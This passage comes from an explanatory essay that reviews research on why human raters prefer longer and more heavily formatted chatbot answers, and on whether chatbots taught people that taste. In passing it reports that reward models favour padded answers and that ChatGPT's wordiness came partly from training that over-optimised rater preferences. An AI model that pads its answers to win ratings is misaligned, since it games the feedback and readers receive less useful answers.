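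The length effect was smaller later in each conversation, when the same model wrote both replies. In those pairs, an extra standard deviation of length added only 1.84 points to a reply's rating. Some of the main estimate may therefore reflect differences between models that their average scores do not capture. Participants may also have judged replies differently later in a conversation.

Length also mattered more for some questions than for others. Its effect rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of length in the participant's own message, and was 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial topics. These results fit a desire for enough detail better than a simple taste for length, which would presumably be the same whatever the question. People who want enough detail would care more about length when a question is complicated or has several sides.

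After each conversation, participants rated their favourite opening reply on seven qualities. They judged longer replies to be slightly more "factual and informative": a reply one standard deviation longer was rated 0.09 standard deviations higher on average. This could reflect Ben's reasoning or, equally, Ana's, because longer replies usually do contain more information. Chen and colleagues also counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, as a rough measure of factual density. Density had almost no association with perceived factuality (0.01), but if two replies are equally dense, the longer one contains more facts in total. Participants may also have liked a reply first and then rated it highly on everything.

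If people used length as a sign of factuality, those who cared most about factuality should have given length the most weight. But Chen and colleagues found that participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities, stated before the conversations, did not detectably predict how much length affected their ratings. This is weak evidence against the cue explanation, because nearly everyone cared about factuality. Participants rated its importance 89 out of 100 on average, which left little variation to test.

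Participants' own comments were more informative. Using search rules, Chen and colleagues found that 24% of participants had asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% for shorter ones. Both figures are probably too low, because an independent reader's check suggested that the rules caught only about a fifth of such requests. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, even when only requests from earlier conversations were counted. By the researchers' estimate, someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would have a length weight about 6 points lower than someone who never asked for longer or shorter answers, enough to cancel the average preference for length. This is an extrapolation, because few people were that consistent.

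The comments and the variation between participants both suggest that at least some people, unlike Dev, have fairly settled views about length. The average length weight was 0.23, and individual weights had a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would give higher scores to shorter answers. Chen and colleagues could not reliably tell which people those were, because a typical participant had only six conversations. A stable preference for length also need not be a taste for it, since some people may regularly need more detail than others.

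All of these results come from very short answers. The median reply was 57 words, and a length limit cut off 13% of replies mid-sentence, so requests for more detail are hardly surprising. A person who prefers 110 words to 55 may not prefer 500 to 250, and PRISM cannot show whether they do.

### Asking raters for their reasons

PRISM asked people why they chose an answer, and Chen and colleagues found that the stated reasons mostly repeated people's impressions of the answer. Someone who found a reply helpful said they chose it because it was helpful. The reasons had very little connection with measured length. They therefore cannot show whether length made a reply seem helpful, and the participants may not have known either.

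In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o suggest one or more reasons for each of 18,319 Chatbot Arena votes. It suggested clarity for 48% of the votes, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29% and concision for 15%. Thoroughness came up most in politics, agriculture and food, and concision in general knowledge and sports.

GPT-4o guessed these reasons after seeing which answer had won, without asking the voters. When 50 people looked at some of the same pairs, they usually found its reasons plausible, but they too were guessing about someone else's vote. "Thoroughness" could cover both voters who wanted useful detail and voters who simply liked long answers. The figure for concision is more informative, because it suggests that brevity was a plausible reason for about one vote in seven, even on a site where length generally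 helps an answer win.

### When the longer answer is worse

Researchers can learn more by making the longer answer worse in some other way. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions. The versions were about 50 or 100 words long, and some contained factual or language errors, which the researchers checked and edited by hand. One long answer about stress, which contained major errors, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

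The judges were 377 crowd workers in the United States and 20 people the researchers called experts, who all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The ratings below work like Arena's points, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| About three minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
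| About three major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| About three major errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |

The crowd workers rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which means the long answer would win about 58% of the time. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating from these workers by 121 points, while adding three major errors lowered it by only 66. Among the experts, halving the length lowered the rating by 133 points and adding the errors lowered it by 270, so they rated the short correct answer well above the long wrong one.

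Both groups preferred long correct answers to short correct ones by a similar margin, and differed mainly in how much they penalised errors. Wu and Aji think the crowd workers did little fact-checking, which would explain the result even if the workers had no special liking for length. The longer answers appeared to offer about twice as much advice, so a reader who did not notice that some of it was absurd had a reason to choose them. Wu and Aji also point out that "level of detail" was one of the judging criteria.

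The experiment therefore shows that raters can reward detail without checking it. It does not show whether they preferred length itself, because the 50-word answers also had less content. The expert ratings are also rough, since they come from only 200 comparisons. Wu and Aji published the study in 2025, but the answers and votes date from 2023, when people had much less experience with chatbots.

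Better-qualified raters may also prefer longer answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons in which more than 700 clinicians chose between medical answers, and found that the preferred answers tended to be longer. The clinicians had also scored both answers for harmlessness and accuracy in 5,168 of the comparisons, and in 46% of those the preferred answer was no more harmless than the other.

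That figure includes ties. The preferred answer was less harmless in only 4% of comparisons, equally harmless in 42% and more harmless in 54%, so when the two answers differed in harmlessness, the clinicians chose the safer one about 93% of the time. They chose the less accurate answer in only 2% of comparisons. However, the same person gave both the vote and the scores, so a general liking for one answer may have raised its scores for safety and accuracy.

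Elhassan and colleagues also report that "surface" features predicted votes slightly better than safety and accuracy did. But these features include the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness as well as length. Completeness is part of the substance of a medical answer, and a clinician who wants a complete answer has a good reason to prefer a longer one.

Clinicians also gave about half of the long answers a failing score for accuracy, compared with a quarter of the short ones. This may be partly because difficult cases lead to both longer answers and more mistakes, since failure rates were also higher for long case descriptions. Still, length was a poor guide to accuracy across the whole collection, even if it was a better guide when comparing two answers to the same question.

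### Changing the style and keeping the content

An experiment that rewrites an answer in another style avoids the main weakness of the regressions if the rewriting leaves the content unchanged.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closest to this. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o answer each one. GPT-4o then lengthened each answer, with instructions to change nothing else, and afterwards shortened the longer version. Three people compared the two rewrites, and the majority decided. Any awkwardness that comes from rewriting should have affected both versions.

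People preferred the longer version only about 34% of the time, excluding ties and split decisions. That left 89 pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. So when extra words added little or no content, people tended to prefer the shorter answer. On the same kind of pair, reward models scored the longer answer higher 60% of the time.

The result is hard to reconcile with a strong taste for length. It also suggests that raters notice padding, even if they use length as a cue. But the longer versions could be badly written. In one of the researchers' examples, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes one about "muscular fortification" and "enhanced cardiovascular system functionality". Someone who likes long, well-written answers might reject that. The raters also had to justify each choice in writing, so they probably read more carefully than a casual visitor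 to Arena does.

People favored added formatting far more often than added length. When GPT-4o made an answer more structured, for instance by turning a sentence into a numbered list, people chose the structured version roughly nine times out of ten. In ordinary preference data, when only one of the two answers had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, but those answers also differed in many other ways.

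Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the structure stood out more when little else differed. If two answers have the same content, even a slight preference for lists can decide nearly every vote. A 90% win rate therefore shows that people agreed on which version they preferred, but not that they would give up any accuracy or detail to get it.

Google researchers found a similar preference in *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026), a study of web pages that an AI model builds to answer a question. For comparison, the study included ordinary chatbot answers with and without markdown. On questions from LMArena, raters preferred the markdown version 81.1% of the time and the plain text 1.1% of the time, and were otherwise neutral. On a separate set of questions, many of them about topics that suit a visual answer, such as "Met Gala outfits", they preferred markdown 84.0%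 of the time and plain text 13.5% of the time.

The paper does not state that the wording was the same in both versions. If the model wrote a new answer for each format, the markdown answers might also have had different content. The raters preferred the AI-built web pages to markdown 82.8% of the time on the LMArena questions. Chatbot users had seen few such pages, so the raters were hardly just choosing the style they knew best from chatbots. But the pages could include images and interactive features, and the raters would already have been familiar with websites.

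In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 pairs of replies from PRISM and had some of their 94 participants read them, while others heard a computer voice read them aloud and so had nothing to look at. An increase of one standard deviation in length added 4.9 points out of 100 for readers and 3.5 for listeners.

Most of the length effect therefore remained when people could not see how long an answer was. This fits with people wanting the extra content, although listeners can still tell that an answer is long and might take that as a sign of effort. The difference between listeners and readers was only just statistically significant, and it could also have come from impatience, because listeners had to hear each answer to the end before rating it, while readers could skim.

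The study also gives some support to the idea that many preferences are unsettled. Readers and listeners had the same favourite in only 53 of the 100 pairs, even after the researchers averaged the scores of about nine people for each reply. Both groups gave higher scores to whichever reply came second. Many pairs may have been close, since agreement improved when the researchers counted only pairs with a clear winner.

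### How much of the vote each explanation can claim

Raters in the experiments described above were never told that two answers had the same content, so none of the experiments separates a taste from a cue as the table of tests requires. The evidence can't show how much of the preference for length comes from content and how much from taste, but it does allow a rough ranking of the causes, which differs between length and formatting.

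People most likely vote for longer answers because they want the extra content. Length mattered more for complicated questions, mattered to people who only heard the answers, and stopped helping when it came from padding. The next most likely explanation is probably that people take length as a sign of quality. This is most convincing for raters who cannot or do not check an answer, like Wu and Aji's crowd workers, and it may matter more on public voting sites than in experiments where people have to explain their choices. A taste for length itself has the least support. Some people may well have one, but if most people had a strong one, the padded answers should have done better than 34%.

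A taste for formatting is much more plausible than a taste for length, because people preferred structured answers by a wide margin even when the content was meant to stay the same. The main alternative explanation is that structured answers are easier to read. None of these studies measured whether the lists and headers saved time, so the preference could be a taste, a practical judgement or both. People may also prefer tidy answers because they can look more careful.

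Preferences formed on the spot probably explain much of the inconsistency in votes but, by themselves, little of the tilt towards length. They may also make the other influences look stronger or weaker, depending on what else differs between two answers. Someone who barely cares about lists could choose the answer with a list every time in an experiment and ignore lists in ordinary use.

These studies also leave open whether answers get worse beyond a certain length. Wu and Aji compared only 50 and 100 words. Chen and colleagues' regression has a single coefficient for length, so it could not detect an effect that rises and then falls. The padding experiment shows that extra words can hurt when they add nothing, but it does not show whether useful answers can become too long.

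The best hint of a limit comes from the French votes, where extra length helped long answers much less than short ones. That looks like diminishing returns, but extra length had not yet become a disadvantage. Any turning point would also depend on the question. Three hundred words is long for an answer about boiling an egg but very short for one about contesting a will, so an average over all questions could hide a clear limit for each.

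## What people preferred before chatbots

In its simplest form, the learned-taste claim is that people favour long, structured answers because chatbots got them used to such answers. Few people had used anything like ChatGPT before OpenAI released it in November 2022. If people who judged writing before then already favoured length or structure, exposure to chatbots is not needed to explain why voters favour them now.

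Evidence that people preferred long answers before chatbots can only rule out the simplest form of the claim, that chatbots created the preference. Chatbot use could still have strengthened that preference since 2022.

### Answers from strangers

The nearest thing to a chatbot in 2008 was probably a question-and-answer site such as Yahoo Answers. Anyone could post a question there, strangers replied, and the asker picked a "best answer" or left the choice to a vote. *Knowledge Sharing and Yahoo Answers* (Adamic, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) uses a month of data from the site, with 8.45 million answers to 1.18 million questions.

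Adamic and colleagues randomly sampled equal numbers of best answers and other answers from Yahoo Answers, excluding any that had no competing answers, and fitted a logistic regression to tell them apart. Using only an answer's length, the regression was right about 62% of the time for programming, marriage and wrestling alike, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the number of competing answers and the writer's track record raised the accuracy to 73% for programming and 69% for marriage and wrestling. In a press release, *Users of Yahoo Answers seek advice, opinion, expertise* (2008), Adamic concluded that askers prefer longer replies whatever the topic.

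The regression evaluated each answer alone instead of against its rivals, so the 62% is not a win rate like Arena's. If the lengths of best answers and other answers follow bell curves with the same spread, the 62% would mean that a random best answer is longer than a random other answer about 67% of the time. Some of that gap could come from the questions, because an answer with many rivals is less likely to be the best one, and questions that attract many answers may attract shorter ones. But length was still one of the two strongest predictors when the regression also included the number of rivals.

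The longer answers were often more useful, too. One person asked how to read a binary file in the programming language C. One reply named a function, while the reply chosen as best gave eight lines of code, from opening the file to closing it. When Adamic and colleagues read a sample of questions, they mostly agreed with the choice of best answer. *Predictors of high‐quality answers*, an analysis of 1,600 question-and-answer pairs from the same site, found that completeness, presentation and accuracy were strongly associated with quality, and length only weakly. Length may therefore have predicted the askers' choices largely because complete answers tend to be long.

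Reddit is a closer parallel, because its users can format their posts in markdown. On its forum Change My View, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. *Winning Arguments* (2016) compared 3,456 pairs of arguments. Each pair had one argument that won a delta and a similarly worded one from the same discussion that did not. The winning arguments were longer and had more bold text and italics. Bullet lists were also more common in them, by a margin much too large to be chance.

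Longer replies have more room for bullet lists, though, so the formatting may have mattered only because it came with length. To control for length, the researchers cut the longer reply in each pair to the word count of the shorter one, but they could not count the formatting in the shortened text. Italics were slightly more common per word in the winning replies, which weakly suggests that formatting had its own effect. Still, long replies with lists and bold text were persuading readers on Reddit at least six years before ChatGPT.

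### The persuasive power of a long message

In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) came close to holding content fixed while varying length, which Adamic and colleagues could not do. They first gave 120 students a few minutes to list what they knew about preserving the environment and what they had done about it. A week or two later, the students read an interview in which a biology student gave three reasons for not strongly favouring preservation.

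The interview had four versions, with either strong or weak arguments in a long form of about 160 words or a short form of about 80. The long form made the same points with more words and detail, and people in a pilot test had rated the two forms as about equally strong.

Among the students who had listed the least, those who read a long version ended up about 1.5 points closer to the speaker's position, on a 15-point scale, than those who read a short one. Among the students who had listed the most, length made a difference of only 0.1 points, but strong arguments moved them about 1.1 points further than weak ones. The contrast between the two groups is uncertain, because the test of whether length affected them differently was not statistically significant. The experiment provides stronger evidence that length swayed the less informed students than that it had no effect on the others.

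The students also thought the speaker more expert when the interview was long, but they did not rate the arguments as more valid. Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn from experience to treat longer arguments as stronger, because strong cases often take longer to make. (Years of school essays with a minimum word count might also teach this.) If the students were following such a rule, they had learned to judge quality by length decades before chatbots.

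Petty and Cacioppo had found something similar in 1984 by giving people either three or nine arguments. *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary of the experiment, explains that the arguments concerned a new graduation exam, which would begin either the following year or ten years later. When the exam was ten years off, and so of little concern to the readers, the number of arguments affected their opinions and the quality did not. When it was a year off, quality mattered instead, and extra arguments helped if they were strong but backfired if they were weak.

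People who vote on chatbot answers are often like the students whom length swayed most, because they may not know the topic and little depends on their vote. Psychologists in 1985 could reasonably have predicted that they would lean towards the longer answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that careful raters usually reject padding, which also fits the evidence that extra weak arguments do harm. However, persuasion is not quite the same as preference, since a student could find the long interview more convincing and still wish it had been shorter.

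### Structured but short

The best-known early research on structure supports using headings and lists, but it also supports brevity. *Concise, SCANNABLE, and Objective* (Nielsen and Morkes, 1997) tested five versions of a website. Compared with a version in the promotional style common on the web at the time, a concise version scored 58% higher for usability, one laid out for scanning scored 47% higher, and one in neutral language scored 27% higher. A version with all three changes scored 124% higher.

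SIUE's *Writing for the Web*, a university guide, reprints some of the text, which described tourist attractions in Nebraska. The neutral version named six attractions in a sentence and gave the number of visitors to each. The version with all three changes left out the visitor numbers and put the six names in a list.

Nielsen (1997), in *How Users Read on the Web*, reported that 79% of test users always scanned a new page, while only 16% read it word by word. He therefore recommended meaningful sub-headings, bulleted lists and highlighted keywords, almost the same features that chatbots now produce with markdown. *Applying Writing Guidelines to Web Pages*, a follow-up by the same researchers, reported that their earlier studies had found that readers also want text to be short and to the point. A typical chatbot answer has the recommended formatting but is longer than the researchers advised.

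Liking long answers and liking heavy formatting are therefore separate tastes. Someone can like headers because they make it easy to skip most of the words. If that person votes for a long answer with headers over a long answer without them, the vote is not evidence that they like long answers.

A difference between the tasks explains the change from 1997 to the Arena votes better than the idea that people have since learned to like length. A visitor to a website is often looking for one fact on a page written for everybody, so most of the text is in the way. An answer to the visitor's own question is likely to contain much more that is relevant. People asking questions on Yahoo were getting answers of that kind, and they were already choosing long ones in 2008. Usability also depends on what people can do with a page, while a person who votes on an answer may never have to use it.

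### The first people paid to rate models

Researchers at OpenAI were paying people to compare the output of language models well before ChatGPT. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected nearly 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, each limited to 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words. The researchers gave raters a list of six qualities of a good summary and told them to give more weight to those near the top. Being "short and to-the-point" came fifth, after capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy and serving the same purpose as the post. Raters therefore had more reason to favour a complete summary than a short one.

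Models trained on raters' choices learned to write longer summaries. To find out how much the extra length had helped, Stiennon and colleagues controlled for it. This was in effect style control with length as the only style feature, four years before LMSYS applied the method to Chatbot Arena. At equal length, raters preferred the best model's summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time, around 5 percentage points less than before the correction. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over one trained only to imitate human summaries.

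Those raters also judged some writing done entirely by people. They gave the first three sentences of news articles an average of 6.23 out of 7, and the highlights that news sites had published with the articles 5.54. The opening sentences were about 50% longer than the highlights. The researchers estimated that openings cut to the highlights' length would have scored 5.68, so length accounted for about four-fifths of the gap.

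The raters had good reasons for some of these scores. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 cases in which a rater had strongly preferred the opening sentences to the highlights. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they contained something not in the article.

In another test, people edited summaries to improve them, and different raters chose between the original and the edit without knowing which was which. Raters preferred the edit 89% of the time when it was longer than the original and 76% of the time when it was shorter, so a shorter summary could win if it was better. But the averages imply that about three-quarters of the edits added length, which suggests the editors thought most of these very short summaries needed more content.

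*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes an attempt to keep length from influencing raters' judgements of summaries. Raters comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one had to imagine that each had been written to a budget of its own length, then decide which had used its budget better. With this instruction, length had no significant effect. The raters may still have liked the longer summaries more but done what the researchers asked. Either way, how much length counts in a study's ratings depends on the instructions as well as the raters' tastes.

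By contrast, raters who followed the instructions for WebGPT, a model that searched the web before it answered, would often choose a longer answer, whatever their own taste. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) asked raters to consider first whether an answer contained unsupported information and then whether it dealt with the core question. Additional helpful information came third, even if it did not answer the question directly. Coherence came fourth, and irrelevant information came last, except in extreme cases.

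For one comparison, Nakano and colleagues hired new people who had never seen those instructions and asked them only about accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness. These raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the top-voted answers from a Reddit forum 69% of the time. That figure isn't corrected for length, which may have helped WebGPT a good deal. One randomly chosen question was about why some words count as bad. WebGPT answered it with a paragraph of about 130 words, while the top-voted Reddit answer recommended a podcast in 34 words.

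OpenAI trained its next model of this kind, InstructGPT, on the judgements of a small group. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that describes it, thanks about 40 labellers by name. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT by much the same methods. In the post introducing it, OpenAI (2022) warned that the model was often too wordy. The company attributed this partly to trainers who preferred "longer answers that look more comprehensive" and partly to training that had optimised too strongly for their preferences.

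The post gives no figures, but it dates from the day ChatGPT was released to the public. ChatGPT was already long-winded then, and OpenAI was already attributing this to a human preference, so the public cannot have learned that preference from ChatGPT.

### Whether the paid raters had already learned the taste

The paid raters, however, might have learned to prefer longer answers from reading language model output at work. A WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes, and five people supplied around half of the project's data. If they also did half of the comparisons, they spent an average of about 360 hours each comparing answers, or nine weeks of full-time work. That would have given them plenty of time to acquire a taste for length, if reading model output can teach it. The preference that OpenAI noticed in 2022 could then have been the first case of people learning this taste from models,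 rather than evidence that they already had it.

Stiennon and colleagues checked for something like this, which they called "labeler drift". In most batches of work, they had raters compare the same two kinds of summary, one by a model and one by a person. Raters' preference between the two stayed roughly constant during the project. This is reassuring, but the check could have missed a growing taste for length if the two kinds of summary were about equally long. The team also coached raters to agree more with the researchers and dismissed the weakest performers, which would have helped to keep preferences steady regardless of what raters read.

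These raters also read much plainer text than chatbots write today. Stiennon and colleagues' raters read summaries of about 35 words, which could hardly have given them a taste for 300-word answers. The WebGPT answer about bad words is one paragraph of prose with numbered references. The sample conversations in OpenAI's post have no headers, bullets or emoji, even where ChatGPT writes three paragraphs about a programming problem. Raters could have acquired a taste for somewhat longer prose from such text, but not for headers.

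The new raters' choices in the WebGPT comparison are weaker evidence than they first appear. These raters had not seen the detailed instructions, but they may have worked on other AI projects, and nobody measured how much length affected their choices.

The older evidence does not have this problem, because Yahoo's askers and Wood and colleagues' students had never read a chatbot's answer. Both groups favoured longer text, at least in some conditions. So even if every paid rater acquired a taste for length at work, people can choose the longer answer without having been exposed to chatbots. It is harder to know whether the preference has become stronger since then, because the 62% accuracy from Yahoo and the 56% win rate from Chatbot Arena measure different things, and we can't infer from either what the same people would have chosen in another year.

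### Emoji and dense formatting

People were already recommending and using moderate formatting before chatbots. Nielsen recommended sub-headings, lists and highlighted keywords in 1997, and users of Change My View put bullets and bold text in their arguments. Stiennon and colleagues used highlights that were originally bullet points on news sites, and they told raters to give less weight to whether the sentences flowed so that the raters would not mark the highlights down.

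A 300-word reply with three headers, a list under each and a bold phrase in every bullet is harder to match with anything people read before chatbots. Slides and revision guides may be as dense, but a slide accompanies a talk, and a student may go through a revision guide many times. Someone who asked a friend or a stranger how to sleep better would rarely have got an answer laid out like that. None of the earlier studies tested whether people would have liked such an answer.

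Before chatbots, people already used emoji in text messages and on social media, mostly to convey tone. The closest precedent for an emoji at the start of a heading is perhaps the small symbols in manuals and travel guides, such as a triangle for a warning or a bed for a hotel. But those symbols usually had a fixed meaning, whereas a chatbot may put a rocket next to any heading about getting started. Encyclopedias and textbooks for adults did not decorate headings this way, so a liking for emoji in factual answers is the preference least likely to predate chatbots.

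A learned taste is therefore most plausible for emoji and dense formatting. But there may be little preference for emoji to explain, since Chen, Chiang and colleagues found that extra emoji alone hardly affected Arena votes. The average effect could also be near zero because some users have learned to like emoji and others have grown sick of them.

Dense formatting is a better candidate than length for an acquired taste, because people in later experiments clearly preferred structured answers. But the lack of earlier evidence for this preference doesn't show that it is new, because hardly anyone could have voted for a heavily formatted reply to a personal question before chatbots began to write them. People may have liked such replies the first time they saw one because the replies suited tastes they already had.

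## How using chatbots could change what people prefer

Reading thousands of chatbot answers could change which ones a person chooses in at least four ways. Long answers could come to seem normal. Users could learn that length goes with quality. They could get faster at reading headers and bullets, which would make the formatting more useful to them. Or they could get sick of the style and choose it less often.

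### What users read

Any of these effects should depend on how much of the style a person reads, and that varies a lot between chatbots. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) took answers from five 2024 chatbots and replaced the text with "xxx", keeping only formatting such as headers, bold and bullets. A program trained on the results identified the right chatbot 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often used no headers or bold, while the other four used them more.

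Newer models still differ in how much formatting they use. For *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models write 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 used about six pieces of markdown formatting per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used about one, and GPT-5.4 used none. Essays call for less formatting than most chatbot answers, so these figures are better for comparing models than for estimating what users see. They suggest that the amount of formatting a person sees can change sharply when a company replaces one model with another.

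Reply length also varies between models. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave three models the same instructions and had people open with the same question about a personal dilemma. The median first reply was 191 words from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 151 from GPT-5.4 and 87 from Gemini 3 Flash. Someone who read ten such replies a day for a year would read about 700,000 words from Claude or 320,000 from Gemini.

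People also use chatbots far more than they did. Among the participants in *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up to the PRISM study, daily use rose from 5% in 2023 to 32% in 2025.

### When a change in choices is a change in taste

Economists have long disagreed about whether consuming something changes people's taste for it. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argued that it is more useful to assume that tastes stay the same and look for other reasons why behaviour changes. One of their examples is a person who listens to more good music the more of it he has heard. On their account he wants musical appreciation, *M*, which he produces from listening time, *t*, and skill, *S*:

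$$M = f(t, S)$$

Listening to music builds the listener's skill, so an hour of music gives him more appreciation than it used to. Because appreciation now takes him less time, he consumes more of it, much as he might buy more of anything that fell in price, but his taste for it stays the same.

Stigler and Becker explain habit in a similar way. Finding out whether another shop is cheaper takes time, so a shopper may sensibly keep going back to the same one. A user may likewise stay with a long-winded chatbot because trying others takes effort. Users do seem to form habits quickly. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied the chat logs of 7,955 people and found that their ways of phrasing requests became stable within a handful of sessions. When people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to vary their phrasing again. These findings concern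 what users write, however, and their preferences about what they read may be less fixed.

In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) argues, against Stigler and Becker, that economic life shapes people's tastes and values. He also distinguishes changed preferences from changed behaviour. A new preference should last, and should affect choices outside the setting that produced it. A woman who reads long answers because her chatbot writes nothing else has only changed her behaviour. If she starts wishing her doctor's emails were longer and had headers, her preferences have probably changed too.

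That test rules out some short-lived effects. Rahman and colleagues asked 200 American adults to give advice on three dilemmas and answer questions about their values after each. For the second dilemma, some first discussed it with a chatbot and the rest read a fixed AI-written text. Compared with the fixed text, the conversations moved priorities towards personal goals, such as success, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. By the third dilemma, the difference had almost disappeared. If a chat made someone favour long answers for only a few minutes, it could still affect a vote, but that preference would hardly be a learned taste.

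However, Bowles's test cannot distinguish a taste for a format from skill at reading it. Someone who has become good at skimming bullets might want them in the doctor's emails too, just to save time.

### Long answers become normal

If a chatbot always answers in 300 words, its user may start to feel that a 100-word answer has left something out. A simple way to model this is to suppose that the length a user regards as normal moves part of the way, each week, towards the length of the answers they read:

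$$N_{t+1} = N_t + a\,(L_t - N_t)$$

Here *N*<sub>t</sub> is the user's normal length at the start of week *t*, *L*<sub>t</sub> is the average length of that week's answers, and *a* is the fraction of the gap that closes in a week.

Suppose a user's normal length starts at 100 words, the chatbot writes 300-word answers, and *a* is 0.1. The gap is 200 words, so the normal length rises by 20 in the first week, to 120. In the second week it rises by 18, to 138. It reaches 182 after five weeks and 230 after ten, then levels off just below 300.

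Suppose also that the user votes for whichever answer is closer to their normal length. At first they would choose a 100-word answer over a 250-word one. Their choice would flip when their normal length passes 175 words, in the fifth week. If the chatbot switched to 100-word answers after week ten, the user would choose the short answer again six weeks later. These numbers are invented, and the true value of *a* could be much larger or smaller, or differ from person to person.

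The distinctive prediction is that people come to prefer whatever they usually read, so their tastes could shift toward shorter answers as well as longer ones. Someone who uses a terse chatbot would start to find 250 words long-winded. The change also has a limit, because a user used to 300-word answers has no reason to want 600 words unless the chatbot becomes wordier, as it might through retraining.

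The change would count as a learned taste only if a short answer still looked bare to a user who knew that nothing was missing. Of the four possibilities, this is closest to the popular suspicion about chatbots, but the evidence for it is indirect. Bowles counts mere exposure among the ways people come to like things, and thinks that tastes acquired through repetition can become permanent. If so, the formula is wrong about reversal, and a taste for long answers could persist without the chatbot that produced it.

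### Users learn what length signals

Suppose a user tries a free chatbot that answers in 80 words and is often wrong, and a paid one that answers in 250 words and is usually right. The user could reasonably conclude that longer answers come from better models. Many people could have had a similar experience, since Liu's analysis of Arena votes suggested that strong models tended to write longer answers. If weak models then learned to write long answers too, length would no longer be a sign of quality, and users who noticed would stop relying on it.

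People can learn and unlearn such cues quickly when they find out each time whether they were right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people moving dots of different colours, followed by an AI's pick for the most numerous colour and its confidence score. Participants guessed whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours were equally numerous, so only the confidence score could help. When the AI was overconfident, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten.

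Reversing the cue, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, made the task much harder. Accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of the participants in that group never learned the reversed cue, but even they ended up giving the confidence score almost no weight. That would be enough to unlearn a length cue that had stopped working, because users would only need to ignore length, not treat it as a sign of a bad answer.

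Li and Steyvers model the learning with a rule that also works for length. Let *z* be how much longer than usual an answer is, *w* the weight that the user gives to length, and *v* the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is right. After finding out whether it was right (*g* = 1) or wrong (*g* = 0), the user adjusts the weight:

$$v = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-wz}}, \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha\,(g - v)\,z$$

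The learning rate, α, sets the size of the adjustment. This version uses one learning rate, where the original model has several, and leaves out the user's general level of trust. If *w* is 0.5 and *z* is 1, the user gives the answer a 62% chance of being right. With α at 0.2, a correct answer raises the weight to about 0.58, and a wrong one lowers it to about 0.38. If long answers are right only half the time, the losses outweigh the gains and the weight drifts towards zero.

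Chatbot users often don't find out whether an answer was right, so they may learn very little. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that had always argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned which chatbot to trust.

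Cue learning should therefore be faster for questions where mistakes are easy to notice. A programmer soon finds out that code doesn't run, but someone who asks about sleep or medieval history may never discover an error. There is some evidence that people track an AI's errors by subject. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five confidently wrong answers lowered trust over many later interactions, and when the errors involved one type of question, people lost trust in the AI for that type.

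People seem to treat length as a sign of accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found in experiments that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People could have learned to treat length this way long before they used a chatbot, as Wood and colleagues' students presumably had.

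People's beliefs about an AI can also change which behaviour they prefer. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed one group a video of a self-driving car that drove well and another group a video of one that drifted across lanes and crashed. A third group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of new videos, in which the car drove legally but either quickly or cautiously.

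People who had seen the crash were more cautious than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small. A randomly chosen person who saw the crash would be more cautious than a randomly chosen person who saw good driving about two times in three. The group that saw neither video did not differ clearly from either of the others. Dandekar and colleagues analysed data from only 138 of the 259 people they recruited, and only the choices those people were extremely confident about.

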